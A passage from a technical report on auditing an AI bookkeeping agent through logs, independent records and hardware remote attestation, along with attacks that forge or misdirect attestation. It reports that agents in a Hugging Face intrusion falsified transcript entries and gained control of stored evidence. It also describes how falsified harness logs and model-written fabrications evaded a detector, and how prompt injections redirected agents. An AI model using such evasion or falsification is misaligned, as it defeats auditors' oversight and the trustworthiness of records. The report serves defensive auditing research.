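The log has the same three entries in both histories, so its hashes, signatures and checkpoints can be the same too. An honest witness would countersign the log in either history. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict for A and B. "Supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

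The same argument applies to a longer log. The agent could have made a payment that nobody logged, no matter how many approved payments the log lists. So a log written only by the party under audit can never support the claim that every payment complied.

Refuting the claim is easier, because one violation is enough. Suppose the bank's statement shows that the agent paid the 2,600 euros. Suppose also that the director approves payments in a separate system that the agent and its team cannot edit, and that its complete March records contain no approval for this payment. The claim is then false, even if the firm has lost every other record.

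If the approval system lost an hour of data, the missing approval might have been in it, so Zhao would call that payment undecidable and report the data loss separately. If an employee uses the same bank login as the agent, the bank statement does not establish that the agent made the payment. An approval must also cover the payee and the amount. The director can approve fifty payments at once, but the auditor could not tell whether a general approval of "the March invoices" covered the 2,600 euros.

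To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every payment on the statement with an approval. The auditor would also need reason to believe the agent could not pay by another route, such as an account at a second bank.

Zhao's proof assumes that the firm may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent parties accurately record what passes through them. The first assumption is optimistic, given how easily Dai and colleagues made a harness invent text, but it matters little here because a firm seldom gains by inventing a violation of its own rules. Zhao illustrates the method with constructed records and has not tried it in a real audit.

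### Comparing the log with a second record

A party outside the harness can detect omissions and false entries by keeping its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built such a recorder into their test environment. It recorded every request the harness sent to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this record with the harness's log. An item that appeared only in the outside record was an omission, and an item that appeared only in the log was a fabrication or a rewrite.

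The comparison found every falsehood in the 28 falsified aider runs. In the harder tests that followed, the checking program received one unfamiliar log at a time.

| Test | Altered logs reported | Genuine logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three formats, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
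| The other two formats, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write itself, such as an error message. In the DeepSeek test, the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading the logs, so the figure of 1 in 115 makes the method look better than it is. The GPT-5.5 test is better evidence because the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The comparison reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but those reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. To check that the rules were not too lax to flag anything, the researchers also compared each of 199 genuine logs with the outside record of a different run, and the program flagged all 199.

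They then gave a language model the rules and the outside record and asked it to write fabrications that would escape detection. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because it checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A stricter version, which let each recorded sentence account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine logs in one format. A dishonest harness could use the same trick with payments, logging a genuine one twice to conceal where some other money went.

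A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed the output of any failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic also contained the false result. The second writer had recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded, directly from the test process. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test failed, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

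The design does not check the prompts that a harness writes, since nobody else witnesses them. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the outside record contains only that tool's exit code, and a harness can rewrite that output's text unnoticed. The runs were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes, whereas the bookkeeping agent has six months of payments.

The design also assumes an honest operator, which is a more serious limitation for the auditor. The outside record was stored on the researchers' own machines, and a firm in their position could rewrite it along with the log. The researchers could partly address this because the company that supplied GPT-5.5 had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls in that test, and every copy matched the outside record byte for byte.

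### Where a second writer can stand

The bookkeeping agent has three natural candidates.

| Second writer | What it records | What it misses | Personal data in its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | Payments made without the model; whether the tool results given to the model were true | Whole invoices and supplier notes |
| Tool gateway | Each tool call, with payee and amount | Calls that go around the gateway; whether the bank carried out the payment | Payees and amounts |
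| Bank | Payments made or rejected on its accounts | The reason for a payment; accounts at other banks | Almost nothing it does not already hold |

The bank's statement is the best record for checking whether money moved. Suppose the agent's log lists payments of 1,200, 450, 980 and 300 euros, while the bank's statement lists 450, 980, 300 and 2,600. The 1,200 appears only in the log because the bank rejected that transfer. The 2,600 appears only on the statement, so either the harness failed to log it or somebody else used the account. Zhao recommends giving every action an identifier that appears in both records. The firm could put the log's entry number in each payment reference, so that two payments of 450 euros don't get confused.

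The bank cannot explain why the agent paid. The provider's copies of the model's replies are more useful for that, but they exist only if the provider keeps them. A firm has no such outside record if it runs the model on its own machines or if its contract requires the provider to delete everything.

A gateway sits between the two, but the firm often runs it, in which case it protects the auditor against a misbehaving agent but not against a misbehaving firm. A gateway also doesn't record payments the agent makes by another route, as the aiAuthZ tests showed.

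A witness that countersigns checkpoints cannot replace a second writer. It receives only the log's entry count and hash from the operator, so it would not detect a payment that was never logged.

A second record adds a privacy risk because it puts the same information in another place. In the GPT-5.5 test, the outside record needed to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times their size in the form the researchers stored. A copy of all the bookkeeping agent's model traffic would contain every invoice the model had read. If a supplier asked the firm to erase personal details, the firm would have to get them erased from that copy too.

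Zhao suggests that a second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can access them and how long it keeps them. The date, payee, amount and entry number would be enough to check that the agent logged every payment, but they wouldn't help an auditor who later wanted to know whether a fake invoice had tricked the model. The firm has to choose which questions it wants to answer before it decides what to keep.

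### What investigators could recover after the Hugging Face intrusion

The investigations after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show how incomplete agent logs can be even when people have strong reasons to collect them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not yet know which model had driven the agents. Its later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, covered about 17,600 recovered actions over five days. Hugging Face had retrieved only some of the agents' logs, from an outside machine the agents had used. It matched them with its own platform's logs and deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material.

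Investigators working inside OpenAI had far more evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board where the agents had communicated.

METR used the board as a second record to check the transcripts against. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset.

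The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no transcript that an agent had successfully edited afterwards, but could not rule out that this had happened.

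By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored it, so they could have altered its messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had made material changes, but could not rule that out either. A bank's payment records would have been better evidence in this respect, as long as the agents could not also get into the bank's systems.

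### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, requires the logs to show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

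Article 12 does not require tamper evidence. It does not mention hashes, signatures, outside checkpoints or a second writer, and a plain log file that the operator can edit could satisfy its wording. Some private standards go further. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source agent logger, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that the AIUC-1 standard now requires tamper-evident logs.

In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates when the logging duty takes effect. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only matches and pays invoices probably falls under neither annex, in which case Article 12 would not cover it.

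High-risk systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator may therefore have to decide whether a new model, like the one the bookkeeping agent received in April, is a significant design change. The operator would have a reason to say it isn't, because a significant change would end the exemption.

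Tamper evidence could still enter EU practice through technical standards. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards body CEN, went out for comment in May 2026 and includes a clause on log protection. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much broader than the usual cryptographic meaning. By that definition, none of the 28 falsified aider logs had integrity, although all their hash chains verified.

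## Remote attestation of a running AI system

Remote attestation lets the auditor check what software the firm's machine loaded, because the hardware signs a statement of it. A bank statement can reveal that a payment is missing from the log, but not which program wrote the log. The auditor may have reviewed a harness in January that logs every payment, while in June the firm runs one that skips some. The signing key is inside a chip that should never reveal it, even to the firm that owns the machine.

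### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages: the firmware loads the operating system, which loads the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and adds the result to a register in protected hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend the register by the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

The construction is the same as a log's hash chain, with programs in place of entries. The register starts at zero, and only a restart resets it.

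Suppose the firmware's hash is 21, the operating system's is 34 and the harness's is 60. A toy version of the rule multiplies the old register value by 10, adds the component's hash and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Step | Usual order | Harness before operating system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware: 0 + 21 = 21, register 21 | Firmware: 0 + 21 = 21, register 21 |
| 2 | Operating system: 210 + 34 = 244, register 50 | Harness: 210 + 60 = 270, register 76 |
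| 3 | Harness: 500 + 60 = 560, register 75 | Operating system: 760 + 34 = 794, register 18 |

The same three programs give 75 in one order and 18 in the other. If the rule just added the hashes, both orders would give 115. The order matters because a program that runs early can tamper with whatever loads after it.

Now suppose the firm slips in a rogue program, with hash 45, between the operating system and the harness. The rogue program can lie about everything that loads later, but the operating system has already recorded it, which takes the register from 50 to 60. Adding the genuine harness then gives 78, not 75. (The rogue program could bring the toy register back to 75 by adding a false value, but not a register that uses SHA-256.)

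Nothing measures the first component, so everyone has to trust it. The IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (RFC 9334, 2023) calls such a component a root of trust.

### From challenge to decision

In RFC 9334, the *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* checks that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the bookkeeping case, the firm's machine is the attester, the auditor's checking software is the verifier, and the auditor and the bank are relying parties. To check the evidence, the verifier must get endorsements, in which the manufacturer vouches for the hardware, and reference values, which are the hashes that acceptable software should have.

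Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how this works on Intel processors. With the auditor's software as the verifier, one attestation runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the machine a random number, called a nonce.
2. The processor produces a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
3. A separate signing program, itself in a protected area, signs the report with an attestation key. The signed report is the quote.
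4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates. The attestation key signed the quote, a key that Intel certified signed the attestation key, and Intel's own root key stands at the top. The verifier also checks that Intel has not revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The relying party applies its own rule to the result. The bank might refuse payment orders from an agent whose last successful attestation is more than an hour old.

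Without the nonce, the firm could save a quote from January and present it in June. The nonce shows that the quote is new, but not that the agent is using its latest memory, since a machine restarted from a March backup can also answer a June challenge.

Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations of a processor and an attached GPU, which averaged 1.16 seconds each. They did not check Intel's signature, because their hardware was a pre-production model, and they skipped GPU measurements that their software did not recognise. Both sides of the exchange ran on one computer, so the figure also excludes network delay.

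The verifier can also be a weak point, because it needs different code for each type of hardware, and this code has to process data that an attacker may have prepared. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lets the attester supply the checking code along with its evidence and runs that code in a sandbox, an isolated area that should keep it from harming the verifier. An attester could send code that approves everything, just as the sender of an AIVS file could bundle a dishonest checking program. TrustMee therefore puts the hash of the checking code, and its signer's key if there is one, into the signed result, and the relying party decides whether to trust that code.

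### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Measured boot records what a machine loaded, but it does not stop the machine's owner from changing the program in memory afterward. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent that. The most common kind for AI work is the confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's software never has. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX much easier to use than SGX, but anyone who relies on TDX has to trust a whole operating system.

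A confidential virtual machine keeps out the cloud company, but it may not keep out the firm running the AI system. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage their servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Their system, EnclaveX, measures each application separately and releases its decryption keys only after the application passes attestation. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. An auditor who doubts the firm should therefore check that the measured software gives the firm's own staff no way in.

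Large models run on GPUs, which need their own attestation. When a verifier sends a nonce, an Nvidia Hopper GPU returns a report signed with a key that it created at startup. The GPU's permanent identity key certifies the new key, and Nvidia's certificates authenticate the identity key. The verifier then compares the report with Nvidia's expected values for the GPU's firmware and driver. A match shows that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, but not which model it is running. The report doesn't cover the model's weights because they are data, so software on the CPU has to hash them.

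The two reports must also be linked, or the firm could pair a good report from its processor with one from a GPU in another building. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that links them. Measured software inside the confidential virtual machine first attests the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it. The software then requests a signed report from the processor that includes three values: the user's nonce, the hash of the GPU's report, and the hash of a fresh public key. If anyone substitutes a different GPU report, its hash will not match the signed one. The public key lets the user send encrypted requests that only the attested software can read.

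### What a quote leaves out

A quote normally describes what the machine loaded at launch. If the bookkeeping agent reads a fake invoice at noon and starts obeying instructions hidden in it, a quote taken that afternoon will still pass verification, because the program has not changed. Nor will a quote reflect notes that the agent adds to its memory or scripts that it downloads later, unless the measured software hashes them.

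*Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides evidence into three kinds, covering the platform, the software image and the software's behaviour while running. The third kind is the least developed, and the draft's announcement, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, calls continuous attestation at runtime "largely undefined".

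A quote also covers only the machine that produced it. A firm that rents a model from a provider can attest its own harness, but the provider would have to attest the computers that run the model.

If the register should read 75 and does read 75, the measurement matches the reference value, and the auditor knows that the machine loaded the expected software. The auditor still doesn't know whether that software logs every payment. A firm could truthfully attest a dishonest harness, so someone has to read the published code to check what it does. They also have to confirm that this code produces the measured program, ideally by compiling it themselves and getting the same hash.

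Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the AI model on a user's own iPhone or Mac, uses remote attestation on a large scale. According to the design Apple published in June 2024, Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public, append-only log. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. If Apple sent one user's requests to a special version of the software, that version would either fail the check or appear in the public log.

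Apple also promised to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it released tools for running the server software on a Mac, published the source code of some components, and offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Outsiders can therefore examine the software that the hashes identify, although a device may trust a release for weeks before anyone outside Apple has seen it. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

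The bookkeeping firm could copy the public log of releases but not the rest of the design. Apple built the service to keep no user data after answering a request, but the auditor wants six months of records.

### How Omega builds an agent's attested identity

Omega measures the parts of an agent as well as the machine. Its lowest layer, a small trusted monitor, starts first, and the processor measures it. The monitor and the firmware then measure each later layer in turn, and the boot continues only if the measurements match reference values stored in the monitor. Agents run at the lowest privilege level and should be unable to touch the layers that measure them.

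When a user first calls an application, Omega fetches the application's code, model, policy and any adapters from a registry and hashes each of them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one task. After each run, Omega hashes the user's request, the user's own policy and the result, then combines these hashes with the stored ones and a new nonce in one report. Bodea and colleagues call this *differential* attestation because Omega hashes only what is new.

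| What Omega attests | In the bookkeeping agent | When | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | The rented server | At the start | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | The language model's weights | First use | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | The harness | First use | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | An invoice and the resulting payment order | Every request | About 0.2 seconds |

If the firm had used Omega from January, the new model in April would have changed the model's hash and left the others alone, so the auditor would know exactly what to review again. Bodea and colleagues describe the combined hashes as a single agent identity, but the report also includes the request and the result, so it identifies one run of the agent. To compare January with June, the auditor would have to set those aside and compare the parts that should last. (Omega also protects an agent's stored memory, which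 a later section covers.)

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to check the design. They proved that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega instance that ran the requested configuration. The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation works correctly.

The Omega prototype did not implement the design's separation of privilege levels, and its tests ran without trusted boot, so they did not test the chain of measurements on which the identity depends. The tests mainly measured speed. On web tasks such as managing shopping orders, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than a system with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. It took 7% longer than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, a lighter form of isolation. These comparisons exclude hashing time.

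The researchers also tested the policies, which are rules about the tools an agent may call and how often. Hidden instructions made an unprotected agent misbehave in about 98% of attempts, and Omega's policies blocked every attempt. However, the researchers wrote a policy for each type of attack, and blocking one type depended on a user refusing permission. Even when the policies blocked an attack, the agent didn't always complete its task. The best of the three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on. The quote shows that a given policy was loaded. If the firm's policy sets no limit on payments, Omega will still attest it.

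### A logger whose key never leaves measured code

Attestation can remove one of the main weaknesses of signed logs, which is that the firm usually holds the signing key. The logging program starts in a trusted execution environment and creates its own key pair there. It keeps the private key in protected memory and has the hardware include the hash of the public key in a quote. It then signs every checkpoint with the private key. An auditor who checks the quote and then the signature knows which program wrote the log.

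The firm can no longer sign an invented history, because it has never had the key. The same arrangement fixes a weakness in forward-secure logging, where a firm could keep a copy of the first secret key and forge everything after it. It would also have exposed the falsified aider logs, because the altered aider program would have had a different measurement, but it would not have exposed SWE-agent's omissions. These protections all depend on the hardware's secrets not leaking, and attackers have forged attestation quotes.

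Omega keeps a log of this kind, recording when agents start and stop, their calls to models and tools, the policy decisions and the results. Its agents have no network connection of their own, so they cannot bypass the logger as the agents in the aiAuthZ tests bypassed the gateway.

### TRACE and the conversation-record draft

Omega is a research prototype, but companies have begun to agree on a common format for similar evidence. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed the open specification TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 and handed it over in August to the Linux Foundation (2026), which will govern it. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks. It also announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but according to Infosecurity Magazine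 (2026), the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition.

The project page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026) gives an example record for a payments agent. The record is a single signed file with these main fields:

- the agent's name, and the model with a hash of its weights
- the type of protected hardware and its measurement
- the hash of the policy, and whether the system enforces it
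- a label for the sensitivity of the data
- the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript
- where the software came from, and the verifier's verdict
- a link to an entry in a public log

The record combines information that would otherwise be spread across several systems, but the hardware provides stronger evidence for some fields than for others. The example names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights, which a firm renting such a model would have to get from the provider. The sensitivity label is somebody's judgement. The transcript's hash is useful only if the firm keeps the transcript and hands it over. According to the project page, version 0.1 is a preview that may change in incompatible ways.

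A TRACE record can prove what the attested runtime recorded, but the agent may have done things the runtime didn't record. The project's reference software sits where an agent calls its tools through a standard protocol called MCP, so it would miss a payment made by any other route. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore goes too far when he says in Infosecurity Magazine's report that if TRACE comes into wide use, people will be able to limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did".

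The draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, updated on 31 August 2026, describes the log's contents in more detail. A record can contain five kinds of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Birkholz and colleagues want readers to be able to confirm that a record matches the conversation that took place, and they propose using remote attestation evidence (RFC 9334) to make the recording process believable.

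The first version of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues has separate fields for the recording tool and the agent, since a change in the tool can alter how it translates the original data. But the tool's field is optional and requires only a name, so a dishonest firm could enter a false one. An auditor would need an attestation quote that ties the signing key to the measured recording tool.

Attestation cannot prove that the reasoning entries show how a model arrived at an action. These entries contain the text that the model shows as its reasoning, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that this text may differ from the process that produced the action. Some providers also encrypt the text, so the auditor cannot read it.

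However well the hardware protects the logger, it cannot record events outside the system it monitors. If the bank's system returns "accepted" and the bank cancels the transfer an hour later, the log will still show "accepted". An employee with the agent's bank login can make a payment from another computer. The firm can also run a second agent on an ordinary machine and never show it to the auditor.

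### What it costs on current GPUs

In published measurements, confidential computing reduces a GPU's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, but they also report the unfavorable results.

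| GPU | Test | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Chrapek and colleagues: small model, one GPU | 4% to 8% less output |
| H200 (Hopper) | Schambach and colleagues: small model, one GPU | 35% to 63% throughput overhead |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Asad and Grunseid: small model, one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% less output |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Asad and Grunseid: large model, four or eight GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% to 3% less output |
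| B200 (Blackwell) | Asad and Grunseid: training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

Much of the spread comes from software. The GPU computes as fast as before, but every instruction from the processor now crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test on a B200, producing the next piece of text took about 185 instructions. At 12 microseconds each, they add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5 milliseconds, making it about 50% longer. Bundling the instructions avoids most of this delay, and in a synthetic test it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while each piece of text returns to the processor, but a patch removes that wait.

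When several GPUs share a model, the performance loss is greater for short answers than for long ones. With eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens (pieces of words) and about 1% for answers of 2,048. The loss comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the GPUs while they process the prompt, and this overhead is a smaller share of the total work when the answer is long.

The low H100 figure also comes with less protection. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, while Blackwell encrypts both.

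A firm with a modest workload may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion parameters on Intel processors in protected mode and lost less than 10% of throughput on a single processor. For small batches of short requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as the processors to produce the same amount of text. A bookkeeping agent that reads one invoice a minute could run a small model this way, and the auditor would need to check only the processor's evidence.

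## How attestation is forged or misdirected

An auditor who accepts the firm's quote makes four assumptions, all of which researchers have shown can be false: that the processor signs only true measurements and nobody else has its key, that the quote comes from the machine that keeps the books, that the connection in use ends at that machine, and that nobody can take over the measured software.

### Stealing the signing key

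In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had stolen the key behind Intel's attestation with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their device sits between a server's processor and memory and records the encrypted data that passes between them. The server they attacked had a 5th-generation Xeon processor, and Intel's verification service rated it fully up to date.

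The stolen key is the Intel-certified key that vouches for a machine's attestation key. Anyone who has it can create new attestation keys and sign quotes with whatever measurements they like, on any computer. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual says in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that this takes about 15 minutes, and that a forged quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. With such a key, the bookkeeping firm could run a harness that skips payments and still send the auditor a quote with the approved harness's measurement, the auditor's nonce and valid certificates up to Intel's root.

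Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation with evidence from a different computer, while their own GPU work ran without protection. Omega includes a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report. This safeguard would not have stopped them, because anyone who can sign the processor's report can put any hash in it. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, and a protected logger keeps its private key in the same kind of memory.

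The underlying weakness is deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An observer cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can see when it recurs, and can recognise it once they know what data produced it. A signing program uses its key in small pieces, and each piece determines which of a few stored values the program reads next, so an observer who recognises the value learns that piece of the key.

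Intel's older consumer chips varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. The server design protects up to a terabyte but gives up that variation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) reports that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change the encryption, so the affected processors, which are the 4th and 5th Xeon generations and Xeon 6, will stay vulnerable.

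Two attacks published a month earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked on older DDR4 memory. WireTap also exploited repeated ciphertext. Its developers used a forged quote to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and obtain the network's secret seed. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the processor reads encrypted data from the wrong place. The processor accepts the data because the encryption engine never checks whether anyone has moved it (Keysight, 2025).

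Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone, with no physical access, to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's signing keys from this secret and the firmware version, so that a machine with outdated firmware cannot pass as an updated one. Anyone who has the root secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version. The attack requires control of the host's software and firmware, which a firm has on its own server. AMD responded that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

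### Genuine signatures on false measurements

An attacker may not need the signing key to forge an attestation. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a device that blocks selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps memory secret but doesn't verify that it is current. On Intel TDX, an attacker can start a virtual machine with any software and replace its stored measurement with that of an approved program, and the processor will sign the false value. Installing the device takes one brief visit to the machine, and its parts cost $159, excluding development and assembly. Unlike a stolen Intel key, which works anywhere, this forgery works only on a machine that has the device.

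An attack called Fabricked produced false AMD attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could interfere with the processor's start-up so that its protections never took effect, although the processor reported that they had. ETH Zurich researchers published the attack in April 2026, and AMD issued firmware updates. A verifier can refuse reports from older firmware, but this check is weak on a Milan processor because an attacker with the root secret can also forge the firmware version.

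### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD say that attacks like TEE.fail are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks a product should withstand. AMD also says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that such hardware is supposed to protect against physical access.

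The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider and trusts it to guard the building. But many services use attestation so that users don't have to trust whoever holds the machine. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, relied on TDX for this. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to these attacks either already screened its operators by other means or began to do so.

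If the bookkeeping firm keeps the server in its own office, the auditor is as exposed as BuilderNet's users were. If the server is in a well-guarded data centre, the firm's staff would need an insider's help to reach its memory. So the auditor needs to know where the server is, which an ordinary attestation quote does not show.

### A genuine quote from another machine

The firm can use two machines to mislead the auditor without breaking any hardware. It runs the approved harness on a rented server and keeps its real books on an office computer. When the auditor sends a nonce to the office computer, that computer forwards it to the rented server and returns the server's quote. The quote is genuine and fresh, but it describes the wrong machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls this kind of relay the primary threat to any proof of a machine's location.

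*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects some relays by using a key that only protected programs on the same machine can derive. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and the program the client is using has to decrypt it. If the evidence came from another machine, the two keys differ and the decryption fails.

Other defences tie the quote to a known data centre. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, calls cryptographic proof that a protected workload runs on a known provider's hardware "Proof of Cloud", and compares two methods. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), a data centre's owner signs the identifier that appears in each machine's quotes. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) adds a second set of boot measurements from a separate security chip or a software version of one. These must agree with the quote, which also contains the hash of the chip's key.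 DCEA can therefore detect altered host software, which POE doesn't check.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the approach behind POE to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Any organisation can issue certificates for the processors it manages and withdraw them without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register, which as of mid-2026 depended on people inspecting each processor in person.

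Network delay can also expose a false location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 0.79 milliseconds after the request comes from at most 79 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which 168 measuring points placed a machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A 44-kilometre limit still cannot distinguish a data centre from a nearby office. In another measurement, with fewer points, the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometres.

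A list of approved processors limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, because Intel's certificates tie each key to one processor's identifier. A thief cannot use a key taken from an office server to produce a quote for a processor on the list. But the list doesn't stop the firm in the two-machine example, because the rented server is on it.

The list can also be out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data centre could move an approved server elsewhere, where it would keep passing attestation until its endorsement expired or someone withdrew it.

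### A quote that belongs to another connection

The bank receives payment orders over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It can check the sender's TLS certificate and attestation quote, but both can be valid while belonging to different machines. Attested TLS is meant to tie the two together. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes tests, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, of seven ways to do this. None stopped relays. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

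*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains one cause of misdirected attestation. Many designs tie the quote to a server key that stays the same for months. Someone who copies that key can set up connections with clients from an ordinary computer, show them a valid quote for the key, read each request and pass it on to the real server. The client still gets the right answers and does not detect the interception.

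Their system, TLSLatch, ties the quote to a key that the server creates for each connection, and it holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. A copied long-term key is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker who also controls a protected machine that the client would accept can still succeed, so it makes sense to combine session binding with a list of approved machines. Gu and colleagues assume that nobody can forge quotes.

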